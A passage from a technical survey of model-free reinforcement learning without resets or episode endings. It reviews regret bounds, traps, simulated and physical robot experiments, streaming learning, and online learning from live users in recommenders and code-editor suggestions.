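The constants can matter more than the rates. The algorithm from Bai and colleagues collects 16 × h × τ × √T × (log T)² steps of experience before each update, where T is the total number of steps in the run. Here τ is the longest mixing time of any policy, and h is 1 divided by the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Suppose every policy visits 100 rooms equally often and mixes in 710 steps, so that h is 100. A run must then last more than 4 × 10¹⁸ steps to include even one update, which would take about 140,000 years at a million steps per second.

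Ganesh and colleagues need much shorter batches, but they leave a gap of 7τ log₂T steps between batches to make them nearly independent. With the same mixing time and a million steps of experience, each gap lasts about 99,000 steps, so there is room for at most ten updates. These settings are impractical. The proofs show that model-free learning from one unbroken stream can succeed in principle, but we can infer little from them about how much experience a well-tuned learner would need.

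### Two doors

None of these guarantees covers an environment with a trap. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor with two doors that lock behind it. In world A, the left door leads to a room where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the right door leads to a room where it never earns anything. In world B, the two rooms are swapped. The corridor looks the same in both worlds and gives no reward.

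Let p be the probability that the robot ever goes through the left door, and q the probability that it ever goes through the right one. They add up to at most 1, since the robot can enter only one room and might stay in the corridor. It misses the good room with probability 1 − p in world A and 1 − q in world B. These add up to at least 1, so in at least one of the worlds the robot misses the good room with probability at least 1/2. Missing it loses 1 unit of reward per step forever, so the robot's expected regret in that world is at least T/2 over T steps, for any T.

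Learning a model does not help, because both worlds produce identical experience until the robot chooses a door. Afterwards, the robot knows which world it is in but can't use the information. Prior knowledge can help. A robot that believes world A is more likely will go left, then do perfectly in A and fail in B. Even AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model, would have to rely on its prior. Demski presents learned models as an alternative to assumptions such as ergodicity, but where traps exist, a model-based agent depends on its prior much as it would depend on such an assumption.

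Many model-based methods with guarantees would handle the cellar stairs badly, because they explore by optimism. UCRL2, for example, acts as if the environment were the most favourable one consistent with its experience, so it may go down the stairs if that experience hasn't ruled out a room full of toys at the bottom.

In *NEORL*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) use optimism in a model-based method for robots that learn from one continuous run without resets. They prove that its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, for many kinds of system, but only under an assumption that excludes traps. Under each policy, if a measure of the system's energy is V now, its expected value one step later must be at most γV + K, for some fixed K and γ below 1. With γ = 0.9 and K = 1, the long-run bound on expected energy is 10 from any starting point. They also assume random disturbances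 that can push the system in any direction, so no state is strictly inescapable. These assumptions make the system ergodic, which the policy-gradient methods also require.

### What a model does change

A model can replace much of the waiting with computation. If the robot knows how likely each move is to lead to each room, it can calculate the share of time it will spend in each room under its policy over the long run by solving a system of linear equations, one per room. On the ring of 1,000 rooms, it doesn't have to wander for 71,000 steps to learn this. In small tabular experiments, Riemer and colleagues added this calculation to Q-learning, using a learned model. As the environments grew, these versions had lower regret than standard model-free and model-based methods.

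A learner that only uses its model to generate long imagined runs doesn't have this advantage, because it must still simulate them for the mixing time, which takes computation instead of real experience. An almost correct model can also be misleading about the long run. Zahavy and colleagues compare a process that moves round a cycle of states in a fixed order with one that has a tiny chance of staying put at each step. The two are nearly identical from one step to the next, but the effect of the starting state eventually fades only in the second.

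A model can also predict a trap the robot has never entered. Suppose the robot has rolled down a low doorstep and could not climb back until somebody lifted it. From this, a good model could predict that the robot would be unable to climb back up the cellar stairs. A model-free robot might avoid the stairs too, if its network generalises to them from the doorstep. But if somebody lifted the robot back quickly, it lost little reward at the doorstep, so that experience would do little to lower the value it assigns to a similar drop. This fits Young's broader case for world models. Young grants that value functions generalise too, but less powerfully.

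Every learner therefore faces the worst-case penalty of a large diameter and the danger of an unforeseeable trap. A model-free learner also has to learn from experience what a model-based learner can calculate, and it has fewer ways to recognise a trap before entering it.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

An agent can deal with traps by exploring only where it expects to be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) restricts an agent to policies that, according to its current beliefs, let it return with at least a chosen probability. The robot could inspect the cellar from the top of the stairs but would not go down. This approach requires beliefs about what actions lead to, which a model-free learner lacks.

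An agent can also avoid catastrophe by asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that in general, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and the agent can apply an answer to similar situations, both the frequency of its questions and its losses can shrink towards zero. The agent doesn't need a predictor, because the mentor tells it which action to take.

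### Are the world's mixing times too long to matter?

Demski's remark about the heat death of the universe is hard to dispute if it refers to the complete state of the world, down to the position of every object. But no agent could deliberately reach most such states either, so the world's diameter is also far too large, like its mixing time. The lower bound from Jaksch and colleagues applies to every learner, so on this view learning a model without prior knowledge would be hopeless too.

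A natural reply is that an agent needs recurrence only in the features its policy responds to. Suppose somebody knocks a picture in the hall crooked or straightens it about once every ten years. The complete state of the flat then takes years to mix, but the robot can ignore the picture and learn to tidy cups within weeks.

This reply is exact in a simple case. Suppose the state has a part x, which includes the cups and the robot, and a part y, which includes the picture. If the policy and the rewards depend only on x, and the next x depends only on the current x and the action, then y does not affect any quantity in GPOMDP's estimate, and only the mixing time of x matters.

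The return mixing time, which Riemer and colleagues used for Atari games, is another way to make the same idea precise. It is the number of steps until the average reward stays within a chosen error of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. A crooked picture doesn't lengthen it, because the picture doesn't affect the reward. However, it measures how long an agent needs to evaluate a policy, not how long it needs to work out which actions to change. It can also be very long, since the estimates of 5 and 15 billion steps were return mixing times.

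The reply also needs a qualification, because a feature that the policy ignores can still reduce reward. If the robot never looks inside the hall cupboard, it still loses reward when the door will not open a month later. Every feature that affects rewards or the results of actions therefore has to recur, whether or not the policy responds to it. Some of these features change slowly, as when children outgrow their toys.

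For slow changes, Riemer and colleagues mention an alternative called tracking, in which the agent keeps adapting to current conditions instead of seeking one policy for all conditions. A robot that relearns its routine whenever the household changes needs situations to recur within months, but it must gather new experience after each change. The guarantees above don't cover tracking, because they compare the learner with the best policy for a fixed environment. The exact argument about x and y doesn't cover it either, since that argument requires y to have no influence on x. In a real flat, slow changes usually affect daily tasks somewhat, and how much they distort learning depends on the strength of that effect.

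## What happens in simulated tasks when resets are removed?

Wan and colleagues ran four ordinary algorithms on five simulated robot tasks with every reset removed, so each run was one unbroken stream of experience. The tasks contained no traps, but on three of them, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs.

PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC (soft actor-critic) are all actor-critic methods. PPO learns from its latest batch of experience and then discards it. The other three store up to a million past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. DDPG and TD3 explore by adding noise to their actions, while SAC gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly.

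### Five robots that never go back to the start

Swimmer and SpecialAnt have to move forward as fast as possible. Swimmer is a chain of jointed links, and SpecialAnt is a four-legged robot with legs flexible enough to turn it back over if it flips. HumanoidStandup has to get up from the floor. Reacher has to move the tip of an arm to a target that jumps to a new place every 50 steps, and Pusher has to push an object that moves to a new place every 100 steps. Each algorithm had ten runs of 3 million steps on each task.

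All four algorithms did reasonably well on Pusher, as did TD3 and SAC on Reacher. In half of its runs on Reacher, DDPG learned a decent policy and then lost it. The algorithms failed on Swimmer, HumanoidStandup and SpecialAnt.

Wan and colleagues then restored some resets in three variants of each task. At every step, the robot had a 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 chance of returning to a starting state, whatever it was doing. Rewards after a reset were still credited to actions before it, so the resets did not act as terminations. The table shows how much the best of the three variants improved on the task without resets.

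| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| HumanoidStandup | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Reacher | n/a | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | −0.4% | 0.4% |
| SpecialAnt | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

The percentages compare each policy's lead over a policy that acts at random:

improvement = (reward with resets − random reward) / (reward without resets − random reward) − 1.

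The paper prints this fraction upside down, but only the version here fits the results. This version also explains the missing entry, because DDPG did worse than random on Reacher without resets, which makes the denominator negative. SAC's 1,384% on Swimmer means that its lead over random behaviour was almost 15 times as large with resets as without. On HumanoidStandup, the lead was three times as large.

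Some of the differences in the table are not statistically significant, and picking the best of three variants slightly favours resets. Neither point gives much reason to doubt the Swimmer result, since Wan and colleagues describe the gains there for DDPG, TD3 and SAC as significant. Reacher and Pusher hardly benefited, perhaps because the moving targets and objects already gave the robot new situations to practise on.

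### Two ways in which resets helped

Wan and colleagues plotted the states the robots visited and found that, without resets, a HumanoidStandup robot trained with DDPG spent long periods with its torso at nearly the same low height and angle. It could have moved away, but its exploration was too weak to find a better position. A random reset moved it out of that position without requiring any skill.

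Swimmer had the opposite problem. Trained with TD3, it visited a much wider range of states without resets than with them and never converged on a good policy. Resets kept the angle of its front link near zero, but without them the angle drifted from 0 to −50 radians over the first million steps, or about eight full turns. The link points the same way after each full turn, but the network receives −50, a value it has not been trained on.

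To test this explanation, Wan and colleagues converted every angle to its equivalent within a single turn, leaving the robot's body and the water unchanged. TD3 improved by 347% and SAC by 1,027%, compared with 465% and 1,384% from resets. DDPG improved by 1,608%, far more than it had from resets. Much of the apparent need for resets on this task therefore came from a poor choice of input, which could give the network different numbers when the swimmer returned to the same posture.

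### Robots that choose to fall

In another set of tasks, a fall caused a reset and a penalty of 10 but did not count as termination. Wan and colleagues compared policies trained on these tasks with policies that the same algorithms learned in ordinary episodes, and scored both by reward per step in the continuing task.

The policies trained without terminations had higher average scores in 16 of 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, though some of the differences were within the noise. They also usually fell more often. With SAC, the Humanoid policy trained without terminations received an average reward of 8.0 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while the one trained on episodes received 6.2 and fell once or twice. Results were similar in six Atari games. The test favoured the policies trained without terminations because it counted rewards after a reset, as their training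 had, but it shows that the algorithms could learn without terminations.

Raising the fall penalty from 1 to 100 cut TD3's falls on Humanoid from 275 to 5.5 per 10,000 steps. Unexpectedly, it also raised the reward per step, excluding penalties, from 6.2 to 7.8. A penalty cannot improve the best possible reward from walking, so the learner with the smaller penalty must have learned a worse policy than it could have. In other cases the larger penalty reduced the reward, as with DDPG on Ant, where it fell from 7.1 to 4.6.

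Wan and colleagues also let the robots decide when to reset, by adding an output to the policy for the probability of requesting a reset. Many combinations of algorithm and robot did about as well as with automatic resets, and PPO did better on two robots. On Humanoid, however, every algorithm did considerably worse. DDPG's final policy requested a reset on nearly a third of its steps and earned a reward of 4.1 per step, less than the 4.6 that random actions earn with automatic resets. A robot that controls its own resets first has to learn to recognize the hopeless positions that automatic resets would remove it from.

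### Removing the ending but keeping the reset

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, separated the two changes more carefully. They first removed terminations from SAC but kept all the usual resets. Their version treats a fall as an ordinary transition to the pose after the reset, and uses reward centering.

On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the modified SAC earned more reward per step than ordinary SAC in most runs, but only by diving forward, falling and starting again. It collected less than 1,000 reward between resets, which is roughly what the robot could earn by standing still.

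The standard reward function explains the diving. Hopper receives 1 for every step on which it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. In an episode of up to 1,000 steps, a robot that falls at step 100 loses 900 of those constant rewards. Without termination, it loses only one, and the reset stands it up again with no further penalty. Termination had therefore penalized falling, even though the reward function included no explicit penalty for it.

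Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. The modified SAC then did as well as ordinary SAC, even when both were scored with the original reward function. Similar corrections worked for three other robots, and tasks from a second collection needed no correction. The modified SAC was also less sensitive to the discount factor.

An endless return makes the differences between states harder to learn because it enlarges the part of the values that all states share. Wan and colleagues' experiments with unmodified algorithms included two changes that enlarge this shared part. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced performance in most cases. With automatic resets, it cut the lead over random behaviour on Humanoid by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Adding 100 to every reward severely reduced performance in almost every case.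 Episodes limit the problem by limiting how much reward can accumulate.

Reward centering eliminated the harm from the added 100. It also reduced the loss from the higher discount factor on Humanoid to between 3% and 13%. In tasks without resets, the higher discount factor could still hurt performance badly, and SAC lost half of its lead on HumanoidStandup. Wan and colleagues suggest this happened because the algorithms had not solved those tasks even with the lower discount factor. Centering improved SAC by an average of 158% over 15 robot tasks, but most of that came from Swimmer, and the average improvement on the other 14 was 7%.

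The clearest evidence that a lack of episode endings can hurt performance comes from *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Sharma and colleagues trained SAC to make a simulated cheetah run along an endless plane, with resets at intervals ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. The cheetah never has to return anywhere, so in theory the interval shouldn't matter, but performance fell sharply as it grew. They attributed the drop to the critic, where each estimate depends on the next in a chain that may be 200,000 steps long.

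They set the critic to count all future reward as zero at every thousandth step to break the chain, while the cheetah kept running. This false ending biases the estimates, as an artificial time limit does, but it effectively solved the problem. The same method failed for a simulated fish that had to swim to a target. Once the fish reaches the target, it has to move away before it can practise again, and no change to the return makes it do that.

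### Removing the reset

Farrahi and Mahmood next removed the resets that occur after a fixed number of steps. They kept the resets that follow a fall, because learning to stand up again is a much harder task that the usual reward functions don't teach.

Their main test was a modified version of Reacher, in which a simulated arm earned a reward of 100 each time its tip came nearly to rest at the target, and nothing otherwise. The target then moved elsewhere. They compared runs that reset the arm to its central position every 50 steps with runs that never reset it. Without resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stayed still or pressed against the limit of its joint, and it visited a much narrower range of states during the first 200,000 steps.

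The modified SAC chooses actions for two reasons, to reach a high value according to its critic and to keep the policy random. Farrahi and Mahmood tested these one at a time. With only the critic, they compared three versions over 50,000 steps:

- When they replaced the critic with a new random one at every step, the arm kept reaching targets by accident.
- When they used one random critic throughout, the arm earned nothing in the second half of the run.
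- An ordinary critic that learned from experience did about as badly as the fixed one.

With only the randomness bonus, the arm kept reaching targets, so the problem seemed to come from following a critic that barely changes, which can send the arm in the same direction for thousands of steps. In the 2026 version, Farrahi and Mahmood name a slowly changing critic as a cause of the poor exploration.

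Penalising large movements hardly helped, but two other remedies recovered the lost performance. The first was layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic's network and was meant to stop the critic from valuing a few states far above all others. The second increased the weight on random behaviour whenever the average reward over the latest 100 steps had not improved. Both also worked for an ant robot that otherwise stood motionless against the walls of a narrow corridor, although layer normalisation failed on a physical robot arm. Combining the two led to faster learning on both tasks than random network distillation (RND), a standard method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

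These remedies worked without restoring the resets or the endings and without adding a model of the environment, which suggests that the failures came from a correctable weakness in SAC. The failures were not universal, since SAC learned Hopper, Walker2d and five tasks with rare rewards without timed resets, though it learned some of them more slowly. No single remedy was best on every task, and increasing the randomness made learning fail on two of the five rare-reward tasks.

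### Tasks that the agent has to undo

The fish's difficulty is common in tasks that involve objects. A robot learning to close a door has to open it before it can try again. Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of six such tasks, called EARL, in which the environment resets only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table compares a standard learner under these conditions with one that received resets roughly a thousand times as often. The middle column gives the best result from three methods designed for learning without resets, such as training a second policy to undo the task. Higher scores are better in all six tasks, and the maximum score in the first three is 1.

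| Task | Standard learner, rare resets | Best specialised method, rare resets | Frequent resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a marked place | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Close a door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Operate kitchen appliances | −2,705 | −2,639 | 1,204 |
| Pick up a light bulb | −239 | 729 | 2,029 |
| Walk to places in a pen | −1,041 | −186 | −42 |

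A lack of endings cannot easily explain the standard learner's failures, because it already had the false endings that had restored the cheetah's performance. Sharma and colleagues compared where the agents went. With frequent resets, an agent stayed near the starting states and the goals. Without them, even an agent trained with a specialised method pushed the gripper into the corners of the table and left the peg stuck around the goal box.

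The scores also depend on where the tests start. Every test in the table began from the usual starting states, which the learner with frequent resets had practised from throughout. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random states instead, that learner's score fell by 37%, while the scores of two specialised methods fell by 2% and 14%. The agents that had to return to the starting states themselves had learned to handle more situations.

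### Environments that change by themselves

The environment can also partly substitute for resets. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents with a form of Q-learning on small grid worlds and a food-collecting game. In one grid world, the agent had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad, and only the finished salad earned a reward. They always tested the agents in the original, static version of the task.

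Agents trained in the static version without resets solved none of the test tasks and often got stuck in corners. With resets at least every 200 steps, they solved 12%. Co-Reyes and colleagues then made ingredients keep appearing in random places during training, whatever the agent did. This raised success to 70% without resets and 95% with them. Changing the environment helped more than resets did. It exposes the agent to new situations even while its own behaviour is still poor.

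Too much change made learning harder, and results were worse when the probability of something changing at each step was 0.5 than when it was 0.1. Another approach was to make the environment easy at first. In a hunting task, some deer initially walked towards the agent, and once it had caught those, only deer that fled were left. This led to better final policies than giving extra rewards for partial progress, which sometimes taught the agent to pursue the wrong thing.

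Exploration bonuses were less reliable. One such bonus, RND, had recovered the lost performance in Farrahi and Mahmood's two tasks, but it was not enough in a grid world where the agent had to collect wood and metal from moving workers and make an axe. The agent received no reward until it had completed a sequence of different steps, and visiting unfamiliar states didn't reliably produce that sequence.

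### Removing the store of past experience

Most of the learners described so far had no resets but did have a replay buffer, which let them learn from old situations without returning to them. A buffer is less powerful than a simulator because the learner can review what happened after an old action but cannot try a different one. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed et al., 2024) removed the buffer and required the learner to use each transition once, as it arrived.

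Elsayed and colleagues tested DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on 58 Atari games, and SAC and PPO on 50 control tasks. When the buffer held only one transition, all three typically performed close to the level of random behaviour, even after a search over 30 settings for each task. Their performance generally recovered with larger buffers. Older algorithms designed for streams, such as plain Q-learning, also failed when they used deep networks.

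Training on a batch of stored transitions averages out unusual ones, but when learning from a stream, a single large error can disrupt the whole network. Elsayed and colleagues therefore rescaled the inputs and rewards, added layer normalisation, and limited how much any one transition could change each parameter. Using the same settings for every task, the resulting algorithms often performed as well as algorithms with buffers. In a simulation where the floor's friction kept changing, one of them recovered after each change better than PPO and SAC, whose stored experience could be out of date.

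Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, go further in controlling the updates. Their method first sets how much a prediction should change, for example by a tenth of its current error, and then calculates the step size that would produce roughly that change. It also often performs as well as methods with buffers. However, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes the harder tasks of four-legged walking and object handling as inefficient to learn from a stream alone, and first trains the policy in parallel simulation.

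These results show that a model-free learner doesn't need to store past experience, but they don't show that it can learn without episodes. The benchmark tasks still had episode boundaries, where the algorithms reset one of their running totals. Most of the experiments without resets relied on large buffers of stored experience.

### What caused the losses

The experiments suggest that performance drops without resets mainly because the agent explores less and visits a narrower range of states. Random resets helped even though they didn't end the return. Removing terminations while keeping resets did little harm once Farrahi and Mahmood had corrected the rewards. In EARL, the standard learner still did poorly even with false endings. The main exception is the cheetah, where changing the critic's targets was enough to fix the problem.

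This differs from the failure of credit assignment that one would expect from Demski's argument. An arm pressed against its joint limit, or an agent stuck in the corner of a grid, receives hardly any reward to assign credit for. A model might help it escape, but layer normalisation, more random behaviour and a changing environment have also helped.

However, these tasks barely test credit assignment over long delays. A running robot repeats nearly the same movements with every stride and earns a reward at every step, and a bad movement affects it almost immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, yet a policy that ignores it can still run well. These locomotion tasks include no delayed failure like the badly packed cupboard that will not open a month later. The finding that episode endings matter little may therefore hold only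 where actions have short-lived effects.

The Atari games provide even less evidence about learning without resets. Wan and colleagues kept the resets in these tasks because removing them is difficult, so the results concern only terminations. The robot tasks without resets were reversible by design, and the grid worlds of Co-Reyes and colleagues were only eight squares wide. None of the four studies of resets included a model-based learner, so they cannot show whether a learned model would have reduced the losses.

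## Has model-free learning worked in the real world without a simulator?

Robots have learned to walk, turn valves and insert plugs with model-free methods in the real world, in some cases within half an hour. Companies also train recommenders and coding assistants on the reactions of live users, whom nobody can simulate accurately or return to an earlier state. Most of these systems still used some form of episode, and many of the robots needed a person or a second policy to reset the task.

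### Robots that undo their own work

The tidying robot could learn to scatter the toys itself if no owner does so each evening. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two model-free policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for reaching states that resemble the usual starting states.

The reset policy's value function also works as a safety check. If the reset policy earns a reward of 1 for getting back to a starting state and 0 otherwise, its value for an action is the chance of getting back after taking that action. Before the forward policy acts, the program checks this value and switches to the reset policy if it is too low. A model-free learner can therefore learn one thing that safe exploration requires, whether it can get back, without predicting the states in between. But it has to learn this from experience,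 so early in training it may enter a trap that it can't yet recognise. If several attempts to return fail, the program requests an outside reset.

In a small grid world, a stricter threshold for this check cut outside resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated pushing task, the two policies together earned as much reward as ordinary episodic training with half the outside resets. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a better policy. The method was meant for physical robots, but all these experiments ran in simulation.

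Eysenbach and colleagues also ran the forward policy alone, with no resets, on a task where a cup has to catch a ball. Once the ball was in the cup, the policy earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it stopped practising the catch. It failed when tests began with the ball below the cup. The two-policy version, also trained without outside resets, passed these tests because it kept taking the ball out again during training.

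Whether the forward policy failed depends on the measure. Sharma and colleagues evaluate an agent either by how well it performs when deployed from chosen starting states or by how much reward it collects over its whole life. Holding the ball forever is ideal by the second measure, and if nothing ever knocks the ball out, the agent will never need to catch it again. Resets therefore specify which situations the agent must be able to handle and also give it practice in them.

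In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a physical robot without outside resets. Their three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve and to slide beads along an abacus row, with a camera as its only sensor. People supplied pictures of the finished task, then left the robot unattended. A classifier that learned to tell these pictures from other images provided the reward.

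They first studied the problem in a simulated task where the hand had to move a loose object. In the easiest condition, SAC needed about 200,000 samples with resets and 500,000 without. When SAC learned from images without resets, it never reached the target. Even the runs that earned high reward in training produced policies that did badly in tests, because the object had been near the goal for most of training.

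A policy that always returns the robot to one starting state lets it practise from only a narrow range of positions. Zhu and colleagues instead alternated the task policy with a perturbation policy, which earned reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The tidying robot would then leave toys in places where it had never found them, rather than restoring the same mess each time.

The physical hand learned the bead task in 5 hours and the valve task in 17 hours, and its final policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions. Without the perturbation policy, the robot failed from most of them. This is strong evidence against the claim that no model-free agent can improve without a simulator or outside resets. But the apparatus helped, because the valve could not roll away and the beads stayed on their rod. The task with a loose object, which is harder to recover, was run only in simulation.

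### Learning to walk

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged A1 robot from scratch with a variant of SAC. It learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including a mattress, a lawn and a layer of bark. On flat ground, it succeeded in all four runs. Each run used about 20,000 samples, while an earlier controller for the same type of robot had used 1.2 billion simulated samples.

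The speed came mostly from careful engineering. The program updated the critic 20 times after every action, so it learned more from each sample. Normalisation inside the critic kept these extra updates from distorting its value estimates. Smith and colleagues also restricted how far each joint could move. In simulation, the robot made no progress without this restriction.

The robot trained in episodes, which ended when its body tilted by more than 30 degrees. A separate policy from *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) then stood it up again. People also lifted the robot and turned it round when it was about to leave the training area. This did not end the episode, but the robot earned no reward while its feet were off the ground.

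Smith and colleagues trained the walking policy without simulated experience, but they used simulation to choose the joint limits, the controller's damping and the learning algorithm. The project that supplied the recovery policy had also used about a million simulated samples. The result shows that model-free learning can be fast enough for a real robot once somebody has found good settings, but the 20 minutes do not include the time spent finding them.

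*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained an A1 robot with Dreamer, which trains a policy inside a learned model. This robot started on its back and had no recovery policy. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. People moved it when it reached the edge of the training area, but didn't change its posture. When they later pushed it with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

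With ordinary SAC, the robot learned only to roll over under the same conditions, and people had to free its legs when they locked. That favours the learned model, but SAC ran without the extra updates and other changes that let the first robot walk in 20 minutes. The first robot also had an easier task, because it didn't have to learn to stand up. Neither paper tested the improved SAC on the harder task, and the *DayDreamer* result came from a single training run, so the two papers do not show how much the model helped.

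A second *DayDreamer* experiment is better evidence for using a model. A robot arm had to move balls from one bin to another. It earned 1 for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it back into the same bin, and earned 10 for dropping it into the other. Dreamer moved 2.5 balls per minute after 8 hours. Two model-free methods, Rainbow and PPO, learned only to grasp a ball and drop it straight back, for a net reward of 0.

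This fits Demski's view that models help to connect actions with later rewards. However, Dreamer also relies on a value function, called the critic, to estimate rewards beyond its imagined runs, which last 16 steps, or 8 seconds at this arm's speed. Dreamer's advantage therefore came from combining a model with a value function, and from far more practice per hour of real experience.

### An arm with neither endings nor timed resets

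Farrahi and Mahmood tested their version of SAC on a physical UR5 arm, without terminations or timed resets. The arm faced a monitor showing a ball that kept falling. It pointed at the screen to move a ring that could pull the ball up. The reward was 1 for each step the ball was above a line and -10 for each step it was below. The policy learned from camera images and the arm's joint positions.

Only one of the remedies from the simulated experiments worked on the real arm. The arm learned the task when the program increased random behaviour each time reward stopped improving, with the same setting that had worked in simulation. Layer normalisation repeatedly caused emergency stops, and combining the two remedies also failed. Each method had only one run, so the differences between them may be partly due to luck.

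Of the robot experiments, this one comes closest to learning from one unbroken stream of experience without a learned model. But mistakes were easy to recover from, because the ball existed only on the screen, so it could not break or roll out of reach, and the arm could always try again by moving the ring.

### Practice for robots that already know the task

Most recent work starts from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers first train it to imitate human demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to correct its weaknesses. A VLA model is a policy and, unlike the model in model-based reinforcement learning, need not predict the results of its actions.

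*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) kept a vision-language-action model fixed and trained a small actor and critic to adjust its movements. The robot practised driving screws, fastening zip ties and inserting chargers and Ethernet plugs. After minutes to a few hours of practice, it performed the hardest part of these tasks up to three times as fast. On one screw task, its success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

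The method also makes credit assignment easier by choosing actions in short sequences. The robot acts 50 times per second, so a ten-second attempt contains 500 actions. If it chose ten at a time, the critic would have to pass information about success back through only 50 decisions. The actor also stays close to the VLA's suggested actions, so it rarely has to discover a long sequence from scratch.

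These attempts are ordinary episodes. A person labels each one a success or a failure, and someone or something has to remove the plug before the next one. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the labelling by using a trained network to judge progress. The success rate on four physical tasks rose from about 30% to 90% within 200 episodes. When people also guided the robot's exploration, the success rate reached up to 100% and sample efficiency improved by a further 50%.

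Performance on longer tasks has improved too. *π∗0.6* (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes with a method called RECAP. Xu and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled tasks completed per hour. It alternates between collecting experience on robots and training on everything collected so far, including human demonstrations and corrections. A value function estimates which actions improved the expected outcome, and the policy learns to favour them.

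People usually perform the resets in such work. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe resetting a real scene as human labour, and they built a simulated benchmark to test how vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn when resets are rare. A simulated robot moved objects around a table, with a new task every 80 steps. Two VLAs each reached 65% success when the scene was reset before every task, but 0% and 2% when it was reset every 32 tasks.

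One cause, which was easy to fix, was that the demonstrations had nearly always begun with the arm in the same position, so the VLAs did badly when the arm started a task wherever it had finished the last one. Automatically returning the arm to its usual position raised one VLA's success rate by 10 to 25 percentage points. The other cause was that objects gradually spread beyond the robot's reach, where no policy could have earned any reward.

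Here, a learned reset policy trained to put objects back, as in *Leave no Trace*, did no better than rare resets alone, and a perturbation policy like the physical hand's prevented the VLA from learning any task. Both policies were as hard to learn as the original tasks and could push objects out of reach. Success rose from 14% to 64% when the rare scheduled resets were kept and another was added whenever an object became unreachable. Resetting unreachable objects also worked best when every method had the same total number of resets.

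Policies also coped better with unfamiliar object positions and sequences of tasks when Wu, Fang and colleagues reset the scene every four tasks instead of before each one. Between resets, the robot practised with objects where earlier tasks had left them. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reduces the work in another way, avoiding most physical practice by training vision-language-action models (VLAs) inside a learned video model.

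### Learning from live users

A company with many users can get repeated trials without resets because its system interacts with thousands of people in similar situations at the same time, much as a simulator runs parallel copies of an environment. But the system cannot return a person to an earlier moment and try a different response.

YouTube's recommender is an early large-scale example. Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018). The policy chooses among millions of videos, and a network summarises what the user has watched so far. The learner counts rewards over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation, so it can credit a video for what the user watches next. This limits the return, but nothing resets the user when the window ends.

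REINFORCE normally requires experience from the current policy, but YouTube's logs came from several older ones. The system corrects for this by weighting each recommendation by how likely the new policy is to make it, relative to the old one. If the new policy would show a video with probability 0.02 and the old policy showed it with probability 0.01, the update gives that recommendation double weight. The correction is approximate because it ignores that the two policies would have led users into different situations. Google's researchers reported that a version adapted to showing several videos at once increased viewing time by a little under 1% in live tests.

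Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on even shorter interactions. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), the company gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

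0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor trains its suggestion model with a policy gradient. Under a simplified version of the reward, the model gets a higher average reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it can lead to others. Cursor reported that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

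Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want. These figures don't measure whether the code was better.

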